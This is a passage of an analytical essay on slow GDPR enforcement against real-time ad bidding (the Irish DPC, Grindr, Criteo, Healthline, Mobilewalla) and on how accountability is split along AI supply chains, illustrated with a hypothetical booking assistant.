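The Irish cases stand out even among slow proceedings:

| Case | Start | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish inquiry into Google's exchange | May 2019 | No decision | More than 7 years 6 months so far |
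| Irish inquiry into Google's location data | February 2020 | Fine in September 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| American class action over Google's auctions | March 2021 | Settlement approved in March 2026 | 5 years |
| European Commission's competition case | June 2021 | Fine in September 2025 | 4 years 2 months |
| US government's competition case | January 2023 | Remedy in September 2026 | 3 years 8 months |

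Other regulators' objections can't account for the first seven years of the DPC's case about Google's exchange. Those regulators can formally object only after they receive a draft decision, and the DPC has announced none. The GDPR's cross-border procedure, which people often blame for delays, can add months or years at the end of a case.

It is more plausible that the DPC made the inquiry too broad. Examining "each stage of an advertising transaction" means dealing with publishers, Google and many buyers, whereas Ryan had asked the DPC to start with whether the written rules were lawful. The Belgian regulator examined one framework and one organisation, and reached its first decision in about three years. That decision had flaws, but the courts could review it.

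The location case also took years, although it was much narrower and didn't involve hundreds of outside bidders. It concerned three features of Google's own services between May 2018 and February 2020, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026), which fined the company €403 million. Rijo (2026), in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 2,951 days after demanding an urgent answer*, found that the DPC first sent Google questions in August 2018 and "required an urgent response". The DPC took 538 days to open a formal inquiry and another 2,421 to decide. The auction case's breadth and the difficulty of following data along a chain therefore explain only part of its delay.

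Google also holds most of the evidence, as the companies under investigation do in nearly all of these cases, so the regulator depends on the company's answers. Those answers can be wrong. TikTok said throughout a DPC inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China, then told the regulator in April 2025 that some had been stored there, which led the DPC to open a second inquiry. Nobody has accused Google of misleading the DPC about its auctions, but a careful investigator would want to check its account, which takes engineers as well as lawyers.

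Limited money and staff do constrain the DPC. It had 295 employees at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million, while the number of new cases had risen by 45% in a year. Kroet (2025), in *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role*, reported that the DPC was asking for more money to cover new duties, including some under the EU AI Act. However, the regulator is much larger than it was in 2014, when it had 27 staff, and by early 2026 it had completed 15 large inquiries. It had the means to finish some major cases against technology companies before this one.

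Sweeney puts more weight on litigation. She told a conference that 13 of those 15 inquiries were before the courts and that Irish judges examine the fairness of a regulator's procedure especially closely (Bracy, *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*, 2026). Companies sometimes sue before there is a decision. Meta went to court over a preliminary draft in a case that began with one man's complaint in 2018, and lost in May 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails*, 2026). A regulator that expects a lawsuit at each step has good reason to prepare slowly. This may explain some of the caution in Google's case, but it hardly seems to justify taking seven years to reach preliminary conclusions.

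Litigation also weakens the decisions regulators do make. An Irish court must confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish* (2026) reports total fines of about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million has been paid. In 2025 the DPC imposed more than €530 million and collected €125,000, all of it from a public education body in Dublin. Sweeney argues that orders to change a product matter more than fines, which is probably true, but courts can suspend such orders too. In November 2025 the High Court suspended the DPC's orders about TikTok's data transfers to China until it could hear the company's appeal.

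Critics think the DPC lacks the will to confront companies that the Irish economy depends on. Rudl (2026), in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, notes that three companies reportedly pay almost half of Ireland's corporation tax. They are thought to be Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly, so this is weak evidence about a case against Google. Others point to Sweeney's earlier career at Meta, but she has withdrawn from decisions about Meta and related matters from her years there. She joined the DPC only in October 2025, when the inquiry into Google's exchange was already six years old.

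A lawsuit that the DPC itself brought gives the critics better evidence. In 2022 the European Data Protection Board told the DPC to carry out new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data. The DPC challenged the Board's power to give such instructions, and the EU's General Court ruled against it in January 2025. The DPC had gone to court to avoid being made to investigate further, though a regulator can have respectable reasons for defending its independence. The ruling could also affect real-time bidding. If the DPC's draft on Google's exchange left out the security argument, another country's regulator could object, and the Board could order the DPC to extend its investigation.

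The most likely reason the DPC and the ICO both stopped short of an order is that they found the auctions difficult, legally risky and less urgent than other work, and no complainant could make them change their priorities. A simple reluctance to punish large technology companies doesn't fit the DPC's record of fines. In October 2024 it fined LinkedIn €310 million over targeted advertising, finding that the company could not rely on consent, contract or legitimate interests. A specifically Irish motive wouldn't explain the decision of the ICO, which is in a different country with different interests.

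The delay does harm even if a decision eventually comes. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said of the location case that acting late can do as much harm as not acting at all. Google said the fine in that case concerned old policies it had since changed. It will be able to say something similar about its exchange, where it has altered the contents of bid requests several times since 2019.

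The EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure in November 2025 to speed up future cases. It applies from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Simpler cases will follow a separate procedure with a 12-month limit. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints regulators must accept and when each side can be heard. Lead authorities will have to send their counterparts an early summary of the main issues, so that disagreements about an inquiry's scope surface before investigators have spent years on it.

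Under these limits, an inquiry that opened in May 2019 would have had to produce a draft decision by about August 2021. But the deadlines are meant for new cases, so they should not affect the one about Google's exchange. They also apply only up to the draft decision, so objections from other regulators, appeals and the confirmation of fines can still take years. A regulator with 15 months may choose to ask narrower questions, which could be an improvement in a case like this. Deciding whether an exchange can keep data secure while sending it to hundreds of companies requires much less evidence than examining every stage of an advertising transaction.

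## Did enforcement at the ends of the chain work better?

While the Irish inquiry into Google's exchange continued, authorities in Norway, France and the United States finished cases against four companies on either side of the exchanges: a dating app, a health website, a firm that bids for advertisers and a data broker. Each case concerned what one company had done with people's data, and three also concerned whether the company had checked on the businesses it dealt with. None required a ruling on whether an exchange may lawfully broadcast bid requests.

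### The app and the website

Grindr is a location-based dating app used mainly by gay, bisexual and transgender people. In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council, a public body, complained that the app was passing users' data to several advertising companies. Some of these companies reserved the right to share the data with potentially thousands of others, according to the council's *Grindr is made to pay after a complaint*. Grindr had sent the data itself and needed valid consent to do so, so the complaint didn't depend on tracing those other companies. Users had to accept the whole privacy policy to use the app, and Grindr did not ask them separately about advertising.

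The data were sensitive even without messages or photographs. A recipient that learned only that a particular phone had Grindr installed could guess something about its owner's sexual orientation, much as a bidder can guess at the Dublin reader's health from a page address.

Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner in December 2021, less than two years after the complaint. It had first proposed 100 million, but reduced the fine because Grindr had cooperated and quickly fixed its consent platform, according to ITPro's *Grindr given €6.5 million GDPR fine for selling special category user data*. Grindr had no main base in the EU, so the Norwegian authority did not have to wait for a lead supervisory authority. The appeals took longer than the investigation. Grindr lost before an appeals board in 2023, a district court in 2024 and the Borgarting Court of Appeal on 21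 October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5M Grindr fine for data sharing violations*.

The American case involved Healthline, a business much like the health website in Dublin. It publishes medical articles and sells advertising beside them. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people opt out of the sale of their data and of its sharing for targeted advertising, whereas European law requires companies to ask first. On 1 July 2025 California's attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement, the largest under the act at that time. Kelley Drye's *California AG focuses on contracts, opt-outs, and consumer disclosures in Healthline settlement* (2025) summarises the allegations that Healthline failed to honour opt-outs, used data for purposes the law did not allow, and had contracts with its partners that lacked required protections.

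Healthline had assumed that some partners had joined an industry framework that would supply the terms missing from its contracts, but it had not checked. The settlement now requires it to check. When a reader opts out, Healthline may signal that a partner must act only as a "service provider", a role roughly like that of a processor in the EU. For each partner that agrees to this, Healthline must get written confirmation of which signal has that effect, or download documentation showing this. If it relies on an industry framework, it must check every year that the partner is still a member, according to Venable's *CCPA Health Check* (2025).

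The settlement also bars Healthline from sharing article titles that suggest a reader has already been diagnosed. Of the four outcomes, only this one removes sensitive information from what a publisher sends, and it applies even to readers who haven't opted out. The ban might well cover an article about treatments for depression, but it might not cover one about the symptoms.

### The intermediary

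Criteo is a French company that specialises in retargeting, showing people ads for products they have already looked at. If the Dublin reader looks at running shoes in an online shop that works with Criteo, Criteo's cookie records this. When she later opens a news site, Criteo can bid for an ad slot and show her the shoes again. The shop or news site is supposed to obtain her consent, because Criteo has no direct contact with her.

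Privacy International, a British campaign group, complained about Criteo in November 2018. The original objection was that users had no proper way to withdraw consent, according to noyb (2026), which also complained. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, widened the investigation and found that several of Criteo's partners had placed its cookie without users' consent. According to the CNIL's announcement, reprinted in Otto Schmidt's *Personalised advertising* (2023), Criteo's contracts did not require partners to supply proof of consent, and the company had not audited any of them before the investigation began.

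In June 2023 the CNIL fined Criteo €40 million. It reasoned that Criteo's partners had to collect consent and Criteo had to be able to show that they had done so. JD Supra's *CNIL fines adtech giant* describes this as a "double responsibility regime". Criteo could agree with a partner on who would display the consent pop-up, but it could not transfer its own duty to prove consent.

The CNIL also examined how Criteo responded when people tried to use their data rights. Criteo's database had six tables, and people who asked for their data received extracts from three, although two of the others contained data they were entitled to see. When people asked for their data to be deleted, the company stopped showing them personalised ads but kept their identifiers and browsing histories, which it continued to use to improve its targeting algorithms.

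The proposed fine had been €60 million. Privacy International's *Global AdTech Company CRITEO fined €40 million in France* reports that Criteo asked for a reduction at a hearing in March 2023, citing its €10 million profit the year before. The company still considered the final €40 million "largely disproportionate" and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Criteo Fined €40M by France's Data Protection Watchdog* (2023), stressed that the decision concerned past events. Criteo had already changed several practices during the investigation. Its contracts now require partners to provide proof of consent promptly when Criteo asks.

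Criteo appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and lost on every point on 4 March 2026. It had argued that its identifiers were not personal data because it held no key linking them to names. The court found that Criteo stored each identifier with an IP address, an approximate location and a long record of sites visited and products bought, so it could identify at least some people without disproportionate effort. The same reasoning would apply to a bidder that keeps a file on 7f3a91c2.

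The reasoning for the fine itself is weaker. In PPC Land's *France's top court upholds Criteo's €40M GDPR fine* (2026), the data lawyer Peter Craddock objects that the court found only "some" people identifiable, yet upheld the whole fine partly because Criteo held 370 million identifiers. He suggests that regulators test a random sample. That seems a sensible way to set the amount, but Criteo would still have had to prove consent for the people it could identify. Mark Leiser, an academic quoted in the same article, sees a double standard, since courts demand far more detailed proof when campaign groups sue on behalf of many people.

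### The data buyer

Mobilewalla, a data broker in the US state of Georgia, resembles the losing bidder that the complainants of 2018 had warned about. It bid in auctions to place ads for its clients. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Mobilewalla kept the information in bid requests even when it lost. According to the FTC (2024), the company collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers, each paired with precise locations, between January 2018 and June 2020. Some of the locations revealed visits to health clinics and places of worship.

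Mobilewalla also bought data from other brokers and collected nothing directly from consumers, according to the FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024). Like Criteo, it therefore depended on others to obtain consumers' permission. The FTC accused it of selling sensitive location data without taking reasonable steps to verify that consumers had consented.

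Under the final order of January 2025, Mobilewalla may not sell sensitive location data, and may collect data from ad exchanges only to take part in the auctions. The FTC had never before alleged that collecting auction data for other purposes was an unfair practice, and no court ruled on the allegation because Mobilewalla settled. ICCL, which had sent the FTC a submission about real-time bidding in 2022 with two other groups, overstated the order when it announced that the FTC had ordered firms to stop collecting data from the auctions. Mobilewalla can still receive bid requests if it uses them only to bid.

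The exchanges had already forbidden what Mobilewalla was accused of doing, as AdExchanger's *Reflecting on the FTC's latest settlements with sellers of sensitive location data* points out. Their contracts did not stop it during the two and a half years the complaint covers. Mobilewalla was also easier for investigators to find than most losing bidders would be, because it advertised its data rather than only using it privately. ICCL's *FTC acts against RTB company Mobilewalla* (2024) reports that the company claimed to hold five years of data from 1.9 billion people's devices.

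| Company | Role | First complaint | Result | What the company changed or had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grindr | App | January 2020 | Fine in December 2021, upheld in October 2025 | Repaired its consent platform before the final fine |
| Healthline | Website | The state's own case, announced with the settlement in July 2025 | Court judgment on 28 July 2025 | Must honour opt-outs, check partners' terms and withhold titles that suggest a diagnosis |
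| Criteo | Intermediary | November 2018 | Fine in June 2023, upheld in March 2026 | Added a proof-of-consent clause and completed its agreements with partners |
| Mobilewalla | Data buyer | Campaigners' submission on real-time bidding in 2022 | Final order in January 2025 | Must not sell sensitive location data or collect auction data except to bid |

The two American cases took much longer than they appear to have, because the public record begins when the investigation is nearly over. The FTC announced its complaint against Mobilewalla more than four years after the company's alleged collection had ended. Still, all four cases produced a binding result against the company, which no European case against an exchange has done.

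### Did less data flow?

A fine or an order against one company shows little about the rest of the market. Researchers can test part of that market from outside by visiting many websites, making a choice in each pop-up and recording what the site does next.

In an early study, *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Matte, Bielova and Santos examined 1,426 European websites that used the TCF. They compared the visitor's choice with the one the consent platform stored. On 141 sites, the platform recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and on 27 sites it recorded consent after the visitor had explicitly refused. They tested 560 sites more thoroughly and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them, often a pre-ticked consent box.

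*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula et al., 2024) examined what sites did with cookies rather than what they stored in the consent string. The study's software visited 97,000 websites popular in the EU, interacted with their cookie pop-ups and compared the stated purposes with the cookies that appeared. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected their data anyway. This figure is uncertain because the software had to infer each cookie's purpose and can't have been right every time.

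The two percentages show that sites often ignored refusals years after the GDPR took effect. They don't show that matters got worse, since the researchers tested different sites for different faults. Both studies came before the final rulings against Grindr and Criteo and the settlement with Healthline, so they can't show whether those outcomes changed anyone's behaviour. Tests of web pages also can't detect what a bidder does on its own servers, as Ryan pointed out in 2018.

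Journalists have got further by posing as customers or asking for samples. In July 2024 the German outlets netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk reported that a broker had given them a free sample of 3.6 billion phone locations in Germany. RTÉ (2025), Ireland's public broadcaster, announced on 18 September that its programme Prime Time had found location data from thousands of smartphones in Ireland for sale. Irish Legal News' *Privacy watchdog 'extremely concerned' by RTÉ data broker exposé* reports that a seller offered the undercover team a constantly updated feed with a delay of one to three days.

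The sellers told RTÉ that selling the data did not breach anyone's privacy, because it did not identify the phones' owners and they had agreed to the sale in their apps' terms and conditions. RTÉ's team then used the data to work out specific people's home addresses and daily routines. The sellers' argument about consent was also weak, because an app's terms are a poor basis for consent under the GDPR, as the case against Grindr had shown.

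The DPC acted much faster than it has in its inquiry into Google's exchange. By 26 September it had used its legal powers to obtain the dataset and the names of two companies, and had visited an office in Dublin. On 6 October the DPC (2025) announced that, at its request, the Irish company had agreed to suspend all services involving Irish users' location data for at least 28 days. It had also identified two companies in other EU countries, where the local regulators are responsible for them.

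The suspension was voluntary and temporary, and it provided no way to get back data that customers had already bought. The announced suspension covered only Irish users, so the broker's customers outside Ireland could presumably still buy data about people elsewhere. The Data Protection Commission's annual report for 2025 lists three new inquiries, into a children's hospital, TikTok and X, but none into a data broker.

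RTÉ's purchase does not prove that the locations came from ad auctions, because brokers can also get them from code that app developers build into their software. If Google's exchange withholds precise locations, as the DPC says, it was not the direct source, but another exchange could have been. RTÉ's investigation does show that a buyer could still obtain such data in Ireland more than seven years after the GDPR took effect, and that the DPC learned of this dataset from a television programme.

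### Checking one's partners

A duty to verify partners is easier to enforce than a duty to control the whole auction, because a regulator can identify the company that owes it. Healthline's website is public, and a browser shows which domain set Criteo's cookie. The regulator can then ask the company for its contracts and its proof of consent. If the company has none, the regulator already has most of its case. Criteo had to show that the people behind 370 million identifiers had agreed, so the CNIL did not have to show that each of them had refused.

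How much the check reveals depends on whether a company is checking the firms that send it data or the firms that receive data from it. Criteo had to check the websites that supplied its data. It could have used software much like the researchers' to visit a sample of those sites, click "refuse" and see whether its own cookie appeared anyway. That would be more reliable than asking each partner for a stored TC String, since some sites record consent that nobody gave. Bird & Bird's *CNIL fines adtech company Criteo €40 million* notes that the CNIL left Criteo to decide how to verify its partners. Companies therefore still don't know how many sites they must test or how often.

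Healthline has to check the companies that receive its data. It can confirm that a partner has promised to respect opt-outs, but because it can't see the partner's servers, it has no comparable way to find out whether the partner keeps the promise. Mobilewalla might have passed a check of its promises, since the exchanges' rules already forbade the use it allegedly made of their data.

California asked for much less work than a full audit like ISBA's. The usual objection, that a small publisher cannot audit hundreds of recipients, applies to the full audit. If the Dublin health website had two hundred partners and spent half an hour a year on each, reading a list of signatories and saving a document, it would need about a hundred hours a year. That would be a burden for a site with three employees, but possible. Shared contracts could reduce the work. ZwillGen, the law firm that represented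 Healthline, thinks the state's complaint accepted that the industry's common framework and opt-out signal may be enough for some recipients, though the firm had reason to read the complaint in its client's favor.

Small publishers can afford a paper check largely because it doesn't examine what recipients do with the data. The exchange is better placed to examine this. It chooses the bidders, knows how many requests each receives and how often each one bids, and can refuse access to bidders whose servers haven't been independently inspected. It could also spread the cost over thousands of publishers. A publisher's duty would then be to choose an exchange that requires these inspections, which even a publisher with three employees could realistically do.

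The duty may also lead publishers to deal with fewer companies. If every partner takes time and carries a legal risk, a website has a reason to drop those that bring in little money, so fewer companies receive its readers' data. This favours large advertising firms that publishers already use. Dropping partners also limits only the companies the website selects itself. The Dublin site could cut its list from two hundred companies to ten, but if one of the ten were an exchange, it could still send details of the reader's visit to every bidder it serves.

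## How far does an AI supply chain resemble an ad auction?

The Dublin health website relies on an exchange whose bidders it can't name. Companies that build products on other firms' AI models are often in a similar position. They know their immediate supplier, but may not know who trained the model, whose servers run it or where the training data came from. These companies and their direct and indirect suppliers form an AI supply chain, and their combined data, models, hosting, software and tools produce the system's behaviour.

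*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the main layers. Chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC are near the start of the chain. Cloud companies rent out computing power, and data suppliers such as Scale AI prepare examples for training. Model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, use this computing power and data to train general-purpose AI models. Other companies then adapt these models and build products on them for businesses and the public. One firm can occupy several layers. Google, for example, rents out computing power, trains models and sells products that use them.

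### A booking assistant

Suppose a travel company puts a booking assistant on its website. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that plans steps and acts on other systems to reach a goal. Company A trained the general-purpose model behind it, and Company B offers that model through its cloud. Company C uses the model through B, has trained it further on travel conversations, and has written standing instructions for it. Company D supplies the orchestrator, software that splits a task into steps, hands them to the model or to other tools, and combines the results. D also chose the payment tool, which Company E supplies. The travel company has contracts only with C and D.

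A customer asks an assistant to book two nights at a hotel in Lisbon, which cost €400. She mentions that she has epilepsy and would like a ground-floor room. The assistant books the room but charges her card twice. It also sends the hotel a note that includes her diagnosis, although she only wanted the hotel to know which floor she preferred.

The double charge may have happened because E's tool was slow to confirm the first payment, so D's orchestrator sent the request again and E's tool treated it as a new purchase. D could argue that repeating an unanswered request is normal, and E could reply that its manual tells customers to mark repeats. Alternatively, the model may have asked for payment twice. The note could have resulted from two harmless instructions, neither of which asked for the diagnosis to go to the hotel. C might have told the model to pass on anything that affects a guest's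 stay, and the travel company might have added that guests with medical needs deserve special care.

| Company | What it supplies | What it would normally know |
|---|---|---|
| A | The general-purpose model | How it trained the model; perhaps the text of the conversation |
| B | The cloud | How much computing power the model uses, and when |
| C | The adapted model | Its own travel data and instructions |
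| D | The orchestrator | The order of the steps and each request to a tool |
| E | The payment tool | The card, the amount and the time |
| Travel company | The website and further instructions | The conversation and the customer's complaint |

To explain the double charge, an investigator would have to compare D's requests with E's payments, and might also need A or C to explain how the model behaves.

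### The accountability horizon

Much of the research on AI supply chains builds on *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023). Veale was also one of the 2018 complainants about ad auctions. The paper starts from the "many hands" problem: when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Earlier work mostly concerned people within one organisation, or a vendor that built other firms' components into a finished product. Cobbe and colleagues argue that these arrangements no longer describe how companies make software. Each supplier now runs its part as a service and keeps control of it after the product goes on sale, so A can change its model overnight while the travel company's own code stays the same.

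The accountability horizon is the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant can no longer see who else is involved or what they do. A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps their partners. The travel company knows C and D. It may have heard that C uses B's cloud and D uses E's tool. A is three steps away, and even if C mentions A's model in its advertising, the travel company learns little from that about how A trained it. A, in turn, may not know that the booking assistant exists.

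This makes it hard to follow any rule that asks a company to assess a system's risks in advance. To do that well, a company must know how the developer made the model and how people will use it, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that often nobody knows enough about both. They conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for these chains. That seems too pessimistic about products like this one. The travel company could invent fifty customers with medical conditions, have each of them book a room, and read what the hotels receive. It could find the problem this way without knowing anything about A's training data, though it would need A's or C's help to understand the cause.

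The companies also depend on one another unequally. A loses little if one travel company leaves, but the travel company might have to rebuild its assistant if A withdrew the model. Large providers can therefore impose standard terms that disclaim liability and let them change the service at will. According to Cobbe and colleagues, these providers also tend to call themselves processors in contracts, meaning that they act only on a customer's instructions, even when they use customers' data to improve their own services and are probably controllers for that use.

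A chain can change from one use to the next. A camera system, for example, may call another company's recognition service only when it detects a face. But contracts last longer than individual data flows, so an investigator can expect to find many of the same pairs of companies working together each time.

Cobbe and colleagues think that usually nobody controls the whole chain, but they don't rule out holding one organisation to account. They want regulators to work out who controls which part, and to pay less attention to suppliers that make no real difference to the outcome. In the booking example, B would probably be one of those suppliers. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, goes further and takes the paper to show that there is often no single entity one can legitimately hold accountable for an algorithm's conclusion.

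They also suggest ways to extend the horizon, such as tracking data between companies and requiring AI providers to check who their customers are, as banks do. EU law already helps a little, because the CJEU has held that people have a right to know which particular companies received their data. But a company that doesn't know the recipients' identities may give only categories, so the customer might learn the hotel's name but only that the other recipients were "IT suppliers".

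The horizon also matters less when one company does several of these jobs. If A owned the cloud, the orchestrator and the payment tool, it could investigate the double charge by itself. Google had a similar advantage in advertising.

### The chain as a graph

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents these dependencies as a directed graph. Each node is a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from one node to another if a developer used the first to make the second. A node's parents are its direct inputs. Its ancestors are all its direct and indirect inputs, and its descendants are everything it helps to produce.

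Here is a small graph with the booking assistant and two other invented products:

| Component | Parents | All ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | Web text | Web text |
| C's travel model | A's model; C's travel data | Web text; A's model; C's travel data |
| Booking assistant | C's travel model | Web text; A's model; C's travel data; C's travel model |
| A cruise line's chatbot | C's travel model | Web text; A's model; C's travel data; C's travel model |
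| An insurer's claims assistant | A's model | Web text; A's model |

A's model is an ancestor of all three products, so a change to it can affect them all. C's travel data can affect only the booking assistant and the chatbot. Suppose A updates its model to write fuller summaries. The insurer's staff spend less time rereading claims, and the cruise line's medical team receives useful details about passengers. But the booking assistant now sends a hotel a summary that includes a customer's diagnosis.

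C may be unable to reverse the change. Hopkins and colleagues call control "dispersed" when an upstream company can change its component in a way that downstream companies can't fully undo. They also describe interactions between ancestors that a company can't see. For instance, the same hotel reviews might appear in A's web text and C's travel data. The finished model could then be overconfident about those hotels, and the travel company would have no reason to check.

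Tracing responsibility is harder still because the effects of different companies' training blend in the finished model. Different combinations of upstream choices can produce identical behaviour, so the behaviour alone may not show which company caused it.

Hopkins and colleagues also examined what happens when companies pass explanations along a chain. Their example was a hiring tool that must explain its scores by estimating how much a small change in each input would alter the result. Each company explains its own model to the next, and the last one multiplies these estimates together. For a chain of *d* models, they proved that the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most *k*^(*d*−1) times the first company's error, plus *c*(1 + *k* + … + *k*^(*d*−2)), where *k* and *c* depend on the models and on how precisely each company estimates. If *k* is 2 and there are four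 models, the final error is at most eight times the first company's error, plus 7*c*.

They then ran 50 simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. As chains grew longer and wider, the combined explanation differed more from one made with access to the whole system. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more to get a different result. They assumed that the last company can't afford to query the upstream models thousands of times. A company that could pay for those queries would avoid much of the problem.

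In a second experiment, the researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, using the background of the picture as a stand-in for a sensitive characteristic such as race. They trained base models under fairness rules of varying strictness, then adapted them under the same or different rules. Adaptation could undo the original rule, but the stricter that rule was, the more accuracy the adapted model had to give up for fairness. The base model's rule also mattered more than the rule used in adaptation. However, the researchers adapted each model by retraining only its last layer. A company that retrained the whole model would have more freedom, so the experiment may overstate how much the base model's rule limits the companies that adapt it.

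### What the real chains look like

The graph of actual companies is large but has a small centre. Cen and colleagues started with 36 model developers and searched the web month by month for news of their deals between November 2022 and October 2026. A language model extracted the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. Filtering out unclear entries and rarely mentioned names left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand. Forty-five were correct in every respect, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

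The best-connected 10% of companies held 80% of the established ties. Their share was 85.5% for chips and computing, 84.6% for models and 71.1% for data. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most connections. These figures count publicly documented relationships, so they don't measure market share. A search that starts with model developers will also tend to find them at the centre. Cen and colleagues expect a measure based on revenue to show even greater concentration.

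The map can show links that a company can't see for itself. For example, one entry records that ByteDance used OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. But the map leaves out private contracts, and it can't show whether A's model wrote a particular note to a particular hotel. The SupplyChain object in a bid request does describe an individual sale, though its entries are often wrong.

Hiring software shows in more detail what goes wrong when parts from different vendors interact. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews the literature and three laws on automated hiring. It describes systems in which one vendor's software reads CVs, another's ranks the applicants, and the employer sets the cut-off score. The combined system may discriminate even if each part looks fair when tested alone.

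A hiring system can fail a discrimination test even when each of its parts passes. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate suggests discrimination. Suppose the CV reader correctly processes 90% of applications from one group and 81% from another, a ratio of 0.90. Of those, the ranking software selects 50% from the first group and 42.5% from the second, a ratio of 0.85. Both ratios are above 0.80, but the whole system selects 45% of the first group and about 34.4% of the second, a ratio of 0.765.

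Sharma and Molamohammadi found that the employer often can't inspect the vendors' software, while the vendors can't see how the employer uses it. Even after someone detects discrimination, the company with the legal duty to fix it may lack the technical means. Sharma and Molamohammadi also claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if all of them cooperated fully. Their evidence doesn't support this, since it consists mainly of trade secrets, missing records and vendors who decline to take part in audits, and full cooperation would remove these obstacles. They also recommend auditing the assembled system, which assumes that someone can see enough to do so. Their review contains no new measurements, so it doesn't establish how often parts that are harmless on their own produce discrimination when combined.

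Instructions can also combine without anyone seeing all of them. Companies steer a language model with system prompts, standing instructions that take priority over what the user types. The model's developer writes some, and companies further down the chain add their own. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that each company usually sees only the instructions it wrote, and the user sees none.

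They tested six commercial models from 2024 to see whether the position of information in these layers matters. They told each model that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians or socialists, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. They then asked it to describe all 50 groups, and measured how much the negativity of each description varied with the supposed user. For five of the six models, negativity varied more when the identity was in the system prompt. The gap between the two positions was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and almost zero for GPT-4o mini.

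The researchers also gave the models 40 decisions about scarce resources, such as which of four patients should receive an organ first. They compared the models' rankings with those made without any user identity. For every model but one, the rankings changed more when the identity was stated in the system prompt than when it was stated in the user's message. When the prompts only hinted at the identity, the larger models' rankings changed more if the hint was in the user's message.

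The test did not completely isolate the effect of position, because the system prompts that stated an identity also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. That extra instruction may explain some of the difference. The researchers also couldn't test prompts from several companies together, because they had no access to the developers' prompts. Their experiment shows that hidden instructions can change what a model writes and decides, which makes the explanation of the hotel note plausible, but it doesn't measure how often layered instructions conflict.

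### Two kinds of chain compared

| Feature | Ad auction | AI supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to one transaction | Up to hundreds, most of them losing bidders | Often a handful; six companies and a hotel in the booking example |
| Speed | About 100 milliseconds | Often seconds or minutes for a request, after months of training and adaptation |
| Common message format | OpenRTB, alongside Google's own system | None for the whole chain; many suppliers have their own interfaces, though shared protocols for agents exist |
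| Concentration at the centre | Google, with a leading ad server, an exchange and major buying tools | A few cloud, chip and model companies |
| What each party can log | Its own requests, bids and sales | Its own inputs and outputs, but not how another company's model produced an answer |
| Who chooses the partners | The publisher chooses sellers; the exchange chooses who receives each request | Companies usually choose their direct suppliers in advance; an agent may choose others while it runs |
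| Where the harm arises | Mainly in the data flow itself | In the data flow, as with the hotel note, or in a later act, as with the double charge |

An AI supply chain most resembles an ad auction in what outsiders and neighbouring companies can see. In both, contracts connect pairs of companies, none covers the whole chain, and the person affected knows only the business at the end. The travel company can test C's model, but like Healthline, it can't see what happens on its partner's servers, such as whether C keeps the conversations to train other products.

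The hotel note also causes the same type of harm as the bid request about depression, because in both cases a company receives health information that the person didn't mean to give it. The influence test from the data protection cases could apply to the note much as it does to an auction. The result would depend on who helped decide why and how the diagnosis reached the hotel.

But an AI chain has no built-in equivalent of the losing bidders. The booking assistant sends data mainly to companies that do part of the work. If those companies cooperated, the travel company could list every firm that handled the word "epilepsy", and a regulator could visit each one. The travel company would therefore have less excuse than the Dublin website for not knowing who received the data.

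The double charge is even easier to discover, because it appears on the customer's bank statement. The Dublin reader gets no such sign. Some AI harms are also less visible. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research showing that some job applicants don't know that software screened them, so a rejected applicant may have no more reason to complain than the Dublin reader does.

Finding the cause can be harder in an AI chain than in an ad auction. A page address normally reaches the bidder as the same text the publisher's code supplied, so nobody needs to ask which company made it sensitive. In an AI chain, even a complete list of who received the customer's messages would not show whether A's training, C's adaptation or the travel company's instructions put her diagnosis in the note. Sellers.json and similar records therefore offer only a partial model for AI, even if companies fill them in honestly.

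*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria point mainly to D and E for the double charge, because they could have agreed on a way to recognise repeated requests. The criteria point to different companies for the note, because A's model wrote it, C and the travel company controlled the instructions, and the travel company knew most about its customers. A court would still have to decide how much weight to give each criterion.

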